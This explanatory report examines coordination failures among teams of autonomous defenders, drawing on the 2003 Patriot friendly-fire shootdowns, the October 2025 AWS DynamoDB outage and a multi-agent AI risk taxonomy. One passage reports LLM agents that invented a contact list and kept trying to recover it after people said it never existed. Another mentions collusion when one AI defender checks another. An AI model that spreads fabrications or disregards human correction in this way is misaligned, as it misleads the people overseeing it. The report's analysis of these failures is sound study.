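# Coordination failures and emergent behaviour in teams of autonomous defensive agents

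## What autonomous defenders are, and how a team of them can fail

An autonomous defender is a program or machine that detects a threat or a fault and acts against it without a person approving each action. One example is security software that cuts an infected computer off from the office network. Another is the health checker in a data centre, which sends every server a small request every few seconds and takes a server out of service if it stops responding. An air-defence battery in automatic mode detects threats by radar and fires missiles at them. The newest autonomous defenders run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can plan and use software tools. Such an agent reads a security alert, fetches the relevant logs, judges whether an attack is under way, and may then lock an account or block an address.

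Defenders choose their actions in different ways. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks on emulated copies of them, distinguishes scripted agents, which run a fixed sequence of steps; planning agents, which work out a sequence from a model of the network's current state; reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error for a numerical reward; and LLM agents, which can also explain and criticise their own choices. These differences matter less for coordination failures than one might expect. A fifty-line health checker and an LLM agent can cause the same failure, because the failure comes from what they do to a shared system. Evidence from simple automation is therefore somewhat relevant to AI defenders, though how far it applies has to be argued case by case.

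A team here means two or more defenders whose actions affect the same system, even if nobody designed them to work together. Two products that different departments bought in different years are a team if they act on the same servers. A coordination failure is a bad outcome that comes from how the defenders' actions combine, and it can happen even when every defender works as its designers intended. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government commissioned, starts from the premise that individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system.

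### The loop of observing, deciding and acting

Every defender runs a loop in which it collects readings, compares them with a rule or a goal, acts if needed, and collects readings again. The new readings include the effects of any action it took, so engineers call this a feedback loop. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes much the same cycle for any software that adjusts itself while running, and adds that some systems have several loops that interact.

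The idea dates back at least to IBM's "autonomic computing" programme, which was modelled on the body's autonomic nervous system and launched about two decades before *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022) described it. The programme's goals included self-healing and self-protection, which are not guaranteed to be compatible. *A language for feedback loops in self-adaptive systems* (2018) addresses this kind of problem. If one loop repairs faults and another tunes performance, their changes may conflict unless something coordinates them, for instance by making one loop finish before the other begins.

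The loop is fairly easy to test with a single defender. Engineers introduce a fault and watch what happens. Any change in the readings comes from either the defender or the outside world, including attackers, and the defender can keep a record of its own actions. A second defender also changes the first one's readings, but the readings don't identify it as the cause. For example, a health checker gets the same silence from a server whether the server crashed, an attacker shut it down, or another defender deliberately took it off the network.

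Ordinary defensive work can also look like an attack. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes a library of LLM agents that read network records for signs of intruders. It notes that traffic from management tools, update systems or antivirus services can resemble an attacker's control channel in its destination and timing.

Repairs can also look like damage. In CAGE 2, a widely used simulation in which a blue agent defends a network against a red agent, the blue agent can restore a machine to its original state, but doing so disrupts service for one time step. According to *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), the scoring rule deducts one point for a restoration and ten when the red agent carries out its most damaging action. That penalty is sensible for a lone defender. But a second program that monitors the network for outages will register the restoration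 as an outage, because it cannot tell that a repair caused the disruption.

### An example: isolate, restore, isolate

Suppose a company runs a web shop on ten servers. A security agent is instructed to isolate any server that contacts an address listed as malicious. An availability agent is instructed to keep ten servers answering. When a server stops answering, this agent rebuilds it from a stored copy and reconnects it. Such repairs are routine. *E2E-REME* (2026) trains a language model to write scripts that restart services, change configurations and redeploy components without human involvement.

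1. At 10:00 the security agent finds server 7 contacting a listed address and cuts it off.
2. At 10:01 the availability agent's check of server 7 goes unanswered. Nine servers remain where there should be ten, so it starts a rebuild.
3. At 10:04 the rebuilt server 7 joins the network. The stored copy contains the same program as before, and the program contacts the same address.
4. At 10:05 the security agent cuts server 7 off again.

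By 11:00 the server has been isolated and restored twelve times. Both agents have excellent records, since one has isolated every suspect server within a minute and the other has promptly repaired every outage. Either agent alone would have ended the cycle with a result a manager might accept. The security agent would have left nine clean servers running, and the availability agent would have left ten, one of them suspect. Together they produce a worse result, because customers lose the server for four minutes in every five and any infection has another minute to spread each time the server is reconnected.

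Neither program has a bug. The availability agent could not follow a rule to leave isolated servers alone, because its readings do not distinguish an isolated server from a broken one.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, describe a similar case with two agents and one virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on a cloud provider's hardware. Agent A has orders to delete the machine permanently. Agent B has orders to replace it by deleting it and creating a new one. If B's deletion arrives first, A's deletion fails because the machine is gone. B then creates the replacement, and A, still retrying, deletes it. If A's deletion arrives first, B's deletion fails, but B sees that the machine is gone and creates a new one. Timing and the order of retries therefore determine whether the machine ends up deleted or replaced, and neither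 agent can tell from its first error message that another agent has conflicting orders.

Goujon (2026), an IBM architect, describes an even closer match to the web shop in the book *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*. A security layer treats new nodes as intruders and isolates them, while another layer keeps requesting more. Both cases are illustrations. Li and colleagues use theirs to motivate a design, and Goujon reports no measurements.

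### Telling the failures apart

*Emergent behaviour* is team behaviour that cannot be predicted from tests of each member alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) excludes mere accumulation from the term, so ten defenders that block ten times as many addresses as one are not an example. The server 7 cycle is, because no test of either agent alone would produce it. Anyone who compared the two agents' instructions could have quickly predicted the cycle, but in a large organisation perhaps nobody had seen both.

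*Miscoordination* differs from *conflict* in that it is coordination failure among defenders that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues count a goal as shared only if the agents have identical preferences over outcomes, so two agents that each want the same prize for themselves do not share a goal. In their experiment, two language models acted as drivers that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other had learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models (versions of GPT-3.5) are old, but greater driving skill would not have helped much, since either convention works as long as everyone follows it.

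Conflict is coordination failure among defenders whose goals or orders are incompatible. A practical test for distinguishing it from miscoordination is whether sharing information would solve the problem. When agents share a goal, one can announce its plan and the others can adapt, because none has a reason to lie or deviate. Agents in conflict may know everything about one another and still undo each other's work until someone ranks their orders. The web shop example is close to the border between the two. The company wants its shop both safe and open, but it ordered one agent to keep it safe and the other to keep it open, and as written those orders cannot both be met for server 7, so this is a conflict. If both agents had been ordered to keep the shop open as far as safety allows, and had only lacked information about each other, it would have been miscoordination, and a message would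 have fixed it.

*Oscillation* occurs when corrections that are too strong or too late repeatedly push a system back and forth. Suppose the shop copes best with 40,000 to 60,000 requests a minute, and each of two defenders halves the traffic limit when it is above that range and doubles it when it is below. If the limit starts at 100,000, one defender alone would cut it to 50,000 and stop. Two defenders acting on the same reading each halve it, bringing it to 25,000. At the next reading they each double it, returning it to 100,000. This happens even though both defenders have the same target. Taking smaller steps or taking turns would stop the oscillation. Server 7's going up and down looks similar, but slower agents there would only lengthen the cycle.

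A *cascade* is a chain in which one protective action or failure creates the condition that triggers the next. Suppose ten servers, each with its own health checker, evenly share a load that uses 92 per cent of their capacity. One breaks, and its checker correctly removes it. The load is now 102 per cent of what the other nine can handle, so they slow down and miss their checks, and their checkers remove them too. Repairs can also start a cascade. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the example of a program that rolls back a healthy copy of a service, which cuts capacity just as demand rises.

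A *correlated error* is the same mistake made by several defenders because they share a model, a rule or a source of information. If ten defenders run on one language model and that model misclassifies a harmless file as a virus, all ten will block the file, perhaps within the same second. On a monitoring screen this may look just like a cascade. However, switching off one defender early on may stop a cascade by removing a link, while in a correlated error the other nine would still make the mistake. The distinction matters for anyone counting votes, since nine defenders that agree because they read the same faulty database supply only one piece of evidence.

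Real episodes can mix the two. Gradient Institute describes a public experiment with LLM agents that shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked a second to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts, and the rest took the file as proof that a real list had existed and had recently been corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. The error spread from agent to agent, as in a cascade, but it affected so many because they all relied on one file. Gradient Institute adds that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them less able to correct one another.

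### The Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three modes, by the agents' goals and how people want them to behave. The first two are miscoordination and conflict. They define conflict broadly, to include any outcome where some party could have done better without leaving the others worse off. The third is collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as when pricing programs at German petrol stations appear to have learned to keep prices high. Collusion is a small concern for defenders, because their owners want them to cooperate, but it becomes a larger one if an organisation uses one defender to check another.

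Beside the modes stand seven risk factors, the mechanisms by which a failure comes about. They overlap, and they bear on defenders very unequally.

| Risk factor | Bearing on teams of defenders |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Strong: each defender has its own readings and often no time to exchange them |
| Network effects | Strong: errors spread from defender to defender, and shared models fail together |
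| Destabilising dynamics | Strong: feedback loops and cycles, including oscillation |
| Multi-agent security | Strong: an attacker can compromise one defender and reach others through it |
| Commitment and trust | Some: an automatic response may be hard to call back, above all in air defence |
| Selection pressures | Some, where defenders learn in each other's company |
| Emergent agency | Little so far: a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has |

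The evidence behind these entries comes mostly from outside defence. To illustrate how errors spread, Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Defenders that pass incident summaries along a chain could lose facts in the same way, though the experiment did not test this. Hammond and colleagues' example of destabilising dynamics is the flash crash of May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues call their own discussion of emergent agency quite speculative.

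The scheme fits defenders imperfectly because its failure modes depend on what agents want, and some defenders do not want anything in a useful sense. One example is a device that disconnects a generator when the voltage leaves a set range. Cascades and oscillations among such devices belong under the scheme's risk factors, which depend little on incentives.

### Why the question matters in 2026

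Organisations have begun to run several security agents at once. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists commercial assistants that help sort phishing reports and respond to incidents. It also cites a proposal to divide the work among a team of agents, each handling a single stage, because narrow agents are easier to train. Governments, including the UK with its Cyber Shield, are considering larger teams. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that businesses will soon deploy AI agents of all kinds by the thousands, and reports that having a person approve their actions is not always advisable.

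In August 2026, James Robinson, chief information security officer at the security company Netskope, warned about what could happen when six agents respond to one security incident at the same time (Alspach, 2026, *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’*). If every analyst has their own agents and an employee reports a suspicious email, six agents may contact the same person to offer help. Robinson wants agents to recognise when another agent has already claimed an incident, much as early computer networks detected colliding messages.

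Two other executives gave Alspach more hopeful answers. Harpreet Sidhu of Accenture said that two people already sometimes take up the same case, and that the system that decides who goes first can do the same for agents. Khiro Mishra of Shieldient recommended small agents with narrow roles, so that their work does not overlap. Both approaches work well for six agents doing one job. They help less with server 7, where the agents already had narrow, separate roles but the effects of their actions conflicted. A case-handling system also cannot arbitrate if the program that restores servers never opens a case.

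Robinson described a risk, but the article names no incident in which it occurred. There is very little public evidence from deployed teams of AI defenders. *COHORT* found in June 2026 that defensive agents mostly work in abstract simulators or follow fixed playbooks. The evaluation of *PocketAgents* covers 18 complete runs of two agents. According to *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, most automatic repair still requires manual approval or follows narrow rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, its summary of the taxonomy from February 2025, acknowledges that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged.

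The lack of public reports of such failures is hard to interpret. Few teams of autonomous defenders may be in use with real authority, they may seldom fail, or their owners may keep failures private to avoid revealing weaknesses in their defences. The most complete public records of defenders failing together concern older, simpler machines, and some of the best come from air defence.

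## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003: defenders that confirmed each other's mistake

In the spring of 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery working alone destroyed a British Tornado bomber with one missile near the Kuwaiti border. On 2 April two more Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. Between those dates an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The F/A-18 case is relevant to teams because two batteries and their command post all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and each became more certain because the others agreed.

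### What the machines did and what the crews decided

A Patriot battery has a radar, a crewed control station and several launchers. As MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains, its computers work out the altitude, speed and path of each object the radar tracks, and use them to tell aircraft from missiles and one type of missile from another. The result appears as an icon on the screens of two soldiers in the control station. For identification friend or foe (IFF), the system also sends a coded radio challenge, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The batteries take orders from the battalion's command post, the Information and Coordination Central, which has no radar of its own and relies on the tracks they send.

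Soldiers can run Patriot in semi-automatic mode, where nothing fires until an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls an engineer telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air full of friendly aircraft, and Hawley thought the logic too brittle for those conditions. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriots fired at Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception.

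The crew's remaining job was to notice quickly when the computer was wrong. Accounts differ on how long they had. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, quoted in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, put the time to decide at about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the Patriots' task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, so a friendly aircraft was in danger mainly if the system classed it as a missile.

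There were many chances for such a mistake. The Board counted up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four allied countries, although the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives 41 and 13. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, two of which (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives three in 12 because it includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired. Measured against sorties, the system shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000. Both rates are correct, because a classifier that rarely misidentifies an aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of its firings when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

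### The night of 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The computers could still classify and choose targets, but no missile could launch until someone made its launcher ready again.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the order of events from a summary that US Central Command released 20 months later. One battery identified an aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the coordination centre, which then designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also mistook the aircraft for a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for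 the battery and the unit it was protecting. According to the summary, the matching reports made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident" that they had correctly identified a single hostile missile.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a reporter for the Texas station CBS 11 who had earlier lived with the forward battery, Echo, adds detail from unnamed Army sources. In this account, Echo's screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The symbol also indicated that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile, and it did not look like any of the false tracks the crew had learned to expect. A further page of data would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone could check it.

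Accounts differ over the order to fire the missiles that killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Washington Post, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley reports that the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should be made ready. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at once. The officer either did not know which mode they were in or forgot it under pressure. If Hawley is right, the precaution taken after the Tornado was shot down had created a new way to fail. A routine instruction to ready the launchers could now fire them, so the person giving it had to remember which mode batteries elsewhere were in.

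According to Riggs, whose account here rests on the same unnamed sources, the other F/A-18's symbol then changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile too. A battery about 100 miles to the south received orders to launch, but it was further from the supposed danger and had more time. Its officers looked at the flight data first and held their fire.

### What a second report is worth

The crews' growing confidence was reasonable if the batteries' errors were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that before any report an object has a 1 per cent chance of being a missile, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a battery reports 80 per cent of real missiles as missiles, and 4 per cent of aircraft. A missile report is then 20 times as likely if the object is a missile as if it is an aircraft, so by Bayes' rule each independent report multiplies the odds by 20. Nobody has published the real figures.

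After one report, the odds that the object is a missile rather than an aircraft are 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17 per cent. If a second report multiplies the odds by 20 again, they become 400 to 99, a probability of 400/499, or about 80 per cent.

The second multiplication holds only if the batteries err independently, so that the second misreads just 4 per cent of the aircraft that the first has already misread. If the same cause makes both err, the second battery will give the same report as the first, whether or not there is a missile. Its report then leaves the odds unchanged, and the probability stays at 17 per cent however many batteries are added.

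Real cases lie somewhere in between, and copying only half the time can still remove most of the value of a second opinion. Suppose the second battery repeats the first result half the time and judges for itself otherwise. It then agrees in 90 per cent of cases when there is a missile (half of them automatically, plus 80 per cent of the rest) and in 52 per cent when there is none. Its agreement multiplies the odds of a missile by 90/52, or about 1.7, which raises the probability only to 26 per cent.

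The starting odds that a detected object is an enemy missile matter as much. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, which would make those odds lower.

| Reports of a missile | Probability, starting at 1 to 99 | Probability, starting at 1 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.02% |
| One | 17% | 0.5% |
| Two with the same cause | 17% | 0.5% |
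| Two, half independent | 26% | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 80% | 9% |
| Three, independent | 99% | 67% |

The crews had reason to start with higher odds of a missile than those in the right-hand column, because intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala. But even a crew that started at 1 to 99 would have needed two independent reports before a missile became the more likely explanation. The reports on 2 April were not independent, because the batteries shared a design, its software, and whatever was disturbing the radars that night, and the forward battery's display already showed that others had the track. The coordination centre's agreement deserved the least weight, since it repeated a judgement made from a battery's data. The battery to the south did better by checking the track's speed, which, unlike another battery's icon, could contradict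 the classification.

Tests of a single battery could have supplied the 80 per cent and 4 per cent figures in this calculation, but measuring how often one battery errs when its neighbour has erred requires at least two batteries observing the same aircraft. False corroboration is therefore emergent in a strict sense. The same calculation applies to any defenders that count each other's alarms as evidence, including copies of one AI model, which may have more in common than two radars miles apart.

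### Postol's hypothesis of ghost missiles

Theodore Postol proposed in a set of slides, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, that when two radars made the same mistake about the same aircraft, the radars themselves had caused it. Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already disputed the Army's claims for Patriot in 1991.

A radar measures distance by timing the echoes of its own pulses. Suppose two Patriot radars of the same type, in the same operating mode, are following one aircraft, which reflects pulses from both. If a reflected pulse from the neighbouring radar arrives slightly later than the first radar's own echo, the first radar may register it as an echo from something further away in the same direction. In Postol's example, the delay is a tenth of a millisecond. A radio pulse travels 30 kilometres in that time,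 and the radar halves this to account for the trip out and back, so a false target appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

The ghost also appears higher than the aircraft because the radar is pointing upwards. An aircraft 20 kilometres away along the line of sight and 10 kilometres up would have a ghost 35 kilometres away and 17.5 kilometres up, well above where such aircraft fly. Postol calculated that, for certain altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. The software would then classify the ghost as a missile even though it was working properly.

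This is a hypothesis, and is labelled as one in its title, and the slides rely on estimated positions for the batteries, but several observations fit it. Before the invasion, Riggs watched false missiles appear on screens in Kuwait, and once an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice, as one would expect if the tracks needed several real radars and a real aircraft. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to run so many batteries so close together. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), says that units worked out how to fit in with neighbouring Patriot battalions "on the fly", and that they did not tell each other about the anomalies they saw.

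Official reports give Postol's proposal only limited support. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army command responsible for the Patriots wrote that signals from the mass of electronic equipment on the battlefield had interfered with each other, and that this could have contributed to the mistaken interception of the American fighter. The command did not trace the interference to the Patriots' own radars. Central Command's summary gave no reason for the misidentification. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not discuss ghosts, and notes that the data are often too limited to determine exact causes. By Riggs's account, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

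Hawley, writing in a personal capacity, goes further than the official reports and attributes the 2 April track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In this account, the radar showed a missile that wasn't there, and the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, homed in on the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing* accepts that ghost tracks from neighbouring Patriot radars explain the F/A-18 incident, but says they played no part in the Tornado or F-16 incidents.

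If Postol is right, each battery helped to produce the other's error, and adding a battery to the area would have made both false missiles and agreement about them more common. The arithmetic is the same even if he is wrong, because any other shared cause would have the same effect on it.

### Were people and identification equipment to blame?

A simpler reading of these events is that IFF failed to identify friendly aircraft and poorly trained crews trusted their screens. On this view, the interaction between batteries was a minor detail.

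The Defense Science Board put identification friend or foe (IFF) first among three shortfalls, described its performance as very poor, and was puzzled that years of bad results in exercises had never led to a robust repair. In one exercise that UPI (2003) describes, Patriots "fired on" 50 per cent of friendly aircraft that strayed into their zone while jamming blocked IFF and radio. With IFF restored, the figure fell to 6 per cent. Hawley found that the Army had placed inexperienced people in key crew positions, drilled them in routines, and taught them to trust the system without question. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the training never covered this.

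The Tornado shootdown almost completely supports the simpler reading. The system classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed a failure in the aircraft's IFF transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that this failure was one of several contributory factors. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was operating alone because of a problem with its communications equipment. A Patriot battery could therefore shoot down a friendly aircraft without false corroboration from another battery.

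The argument is weaker for the F/A-18. A working IFF reply might well have saved White, but its absence explains only why nothing corrected the mistake, not how three posts came to make it together. The training explains why operators believed the screen, but not why it showed them a missile reported by several batteries. The crews of 2 April also had their launchers on standby, a safeguard that the Tornado's attackers lacked. That safeguard depended on somebody doubting the track for long enough to look again, and agreement between the batteries removed the doubt. Central Command's summary does not establish that the launchers would have stayed on standby without that agreement, so the most one can say is that the interaction between the batteries contributed, probably a good deal.

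The second shortfall the Board identified was a lack of shared awareness between air-defence systems. It found that data did not flow reliably between Patriots, radar aircraft and ships, so a battery could be "very much alone". The batteries were connected to units likely to make the same mistake, but had little or no connection to the radar aircraft that were tracking friendly flights and could have contradicted them. More links between similar units would have increased confidence without adding information, which is also why designers of such teams are interested in making the members differ.

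The F-16 incident came from a similar gap. AP reported that a Patriot radar locked on to the jet south of Najaf, and the pilot, who mistook the battery for an enemy one, fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. This was miscoordination, although one party was a human pilot, because both sides wanted to protect the same army and a single message could have prevented the shot.

The third shortfall the Board identified was that Patriot operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agreed, but warned against blaming the operators, who had mostly done what the Army had taught them. An Army board nonetheless recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers made ready.

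As an immediate remedy, the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That removed the danger to aircraft, but Hawley observes that it also more or less took Patriot out of the war, because approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles arrived. The Army later rewrote the software that classifies and matches tracks. When it tested a new version in 2006, Hawley's team again saw dropped and wrongly matched tracks, lost connections and simulated shots at friendly aircraft. Ten years after that, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still listed reducing false tracks among the purposes of the next version.

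## Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025: repair programs that undid each other's work

Late on 19 October 2025, repair programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's business of renting out computers and storage, deleted the internet address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The database still worked, but for nearly three hours programs could not open new connections to it in AWS's Northern Virginia region, a large group of data centres. Two more failures followed as other automatic systems tried to recover, and most services did not return to normal until the next afternoon. Gergely reports in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's website.

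The outage was not caused by an attack. Almost everything known about it comes from Amazon, which alone has the logs. AWS published its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* three days later. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Outsiders have since tested whether the sequence of events Amazon describes is possible, but they cannot verify that it took place.

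### The programs and what they protect

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names programs use to find each other on the internet into the numerical addresses they need to connect. DynamoDB's name in Northern Virginia maps to hundreds of load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests over the servers behind them. DNS answers each query with the address of one load balancer, picked at random but weighted by capacity. The DNS records have to change when a load balancer fails or gains servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of records in each region, so Amazon uses software to update them.

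One program, the DNS Planner, monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing load balancers and their weights. Another program, the DNS Enactor, copies the newest plan into Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three identical Enactors run in three availability zones, which are separate sites within the region. They all attempt the same work so that if one zone fails, the Enactors in the other two can carry on.

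These programs are autonomous defenders. The Planner detects a failing load balancer and the Enactors steer traffic away from it, with nobody approving the change. According to Howard, in Kazuya's transcript, most plans added capacity or shifted traffic in ways that could have waited. But the same programs handle emergencies, such as moving traffic out of a zone that is partly failing, and Amazon designed the Enactor to keep working during the worst outages. The Enactors form a team because they all write to the same records.

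Two other kinds of program became involved later. One was a health checker, which is clearly a defender. The other manages Amazon's physical servers and fits the term more loosely, because it mostly keeps records and its only defensive act is to re-establish contact with servers when it loses them. According to Amazon, all of these programs follow fixed rules and none relies on AI.

### How two Enactors deleted a working address

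The Enactors do not communicate directly, because Amazon wanted each to depend on as little as possible. They take turns using a lock, a short record in Route 53 that identifies the Enactor currently allowed to make changes. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. DynamoDB has several names in each region, such as those for newer types of internet address, and each name has its own lock.

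The steps below follow AWS's written account, with plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration.

1. A slow Enactor takes plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use. It is, so the Enactor begins. Its rule requires this check only once, at the start.
2. Another Enactor holds the lock, so the slow one waits and retries, as its rule requires. It misses the lock several times in a row and falls behind.
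3. The Planner keeps writing new plans, as it should, and reaches plan 145.
4. A fast Enactor takes plan 145, finds that it is newer than the plan in use, and installs it for every DynamoDB name.
5. The fast Enactor starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just installed. Without a clean-up, old records would eventually fill the space available in Route 53.
6. The slow Enactor gets the lock for DynamoDB's main name and installs plan 110 over plan 145.
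7. The fast Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 110, which is 35 plans out of date. But plan 110 is now in use, so the main name loses all its addresses.
8. An Enactor that installs a newer plan must, in the same all-or-nothing change, save a pointer to the plan it replaces, so that engineers can go back to it. That plan no longer exists, so the whole change fails, and so does every later attempt by any Enactor.

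The address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time (all times in this account are Pacific). DNS returned no error, because a response that lists no addresses is valid.

The result of the slow Enactor's check was correct at step 1 but wrong by step 6. The lock did not prevent this, because it only stops two Enactors from writing at the same moment and does not check whether the plan about to be written is still the newest. Amazon's engineers had considered that an older plan might sometimes overwrite a newer one, and had judged this harmless because some Enactor would soon install the newest plan again. They were right as long as the older plan was only slightly old. Installing an old plan or deleting it is safe as long as the same plan is not both installed and deleted.

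Gergely complained that Amazon's written account did not explain why one Enactor had been so slow. Howard partly explained this in his talk. The three Enactors normally miss the lock equally often, but that night one missed it several times in a row, and the waits between attempts put it further behind. Howard did not say why it missed the lock so often. Gergely also writes that the Planner sped up just then, whereas AWS says only that it continued to produce plans.

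Two engineers' reconstructions support Amazon's explanation. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used a tool that tries every possible order of events in a simplified program. With one Planner and two Enactors, it found a sequence in which the faster Enactor installs plan 4 and starts deleting old plans, the slower one then installs plan 3, and the clean-up deletes plan 3. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) began with a translation of Younas's model that treated an Enactor's job as one uninterruptible step. The failure could not happen in that version, but it appeared once the model divided the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

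Both reconstructions rely on Amazon's public description and fill the gaps with assumptions, so they show that the explanation is coherent but not that it is complete. They also show why testing one Enactor would not have revealed the problem. An Enactor working alone finishes installing a plan before it cleans up, and it never deletes the plan it has just installed. Even tests with several Enactors could easily miss the failure, because it depends on timing. Howard said such a test might run a million times without producing the sequence that triggers it.

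The Enactors had the same goal, so this was miscoordination, not conflict. Knowing that plan 145 was already in use would have been enough to stop the slow Enactor at step 6. Defenders that reason at length are probably more prone to this mistake than Amazon's simple programs. An LLM agent may spend several minutes on an alert and then isolate a server that another agent has repaired in the meantime. Better reasoning would not prevent this if the agent relies on outdated information about the server.

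Step 8 was a correlated error. Amazon had placed its Enactors in three zones so that they would not all fail together, but, like the Patriot batteries, they all ran the same code, and that code could not handle a missing plan.

Engineers had to make the repair themselves. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause. By 12:38 a.m. they knew DNS was the problem. Many of their recovery tools depended on a working Enactor, so they fixed some of those tools first. They restored the records at 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their systems discarded stored copies of the empty answer.

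### A backlog that fed itself

The database's recovery set off the second failure, in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease, or record of contact, for each physical server. The lease expires unless the manager completes a check on the server every few minutes. These checks require DynamoDB, so while it was unreachable, they failed and leases gradually expired across the region. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

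At 2:25 a.m. the manager began setting up new leases for a very large number of servers at once. The attempts timed out before they finished, and the manager put each one back in the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse", in which a system is fully occupied but makes no progress.

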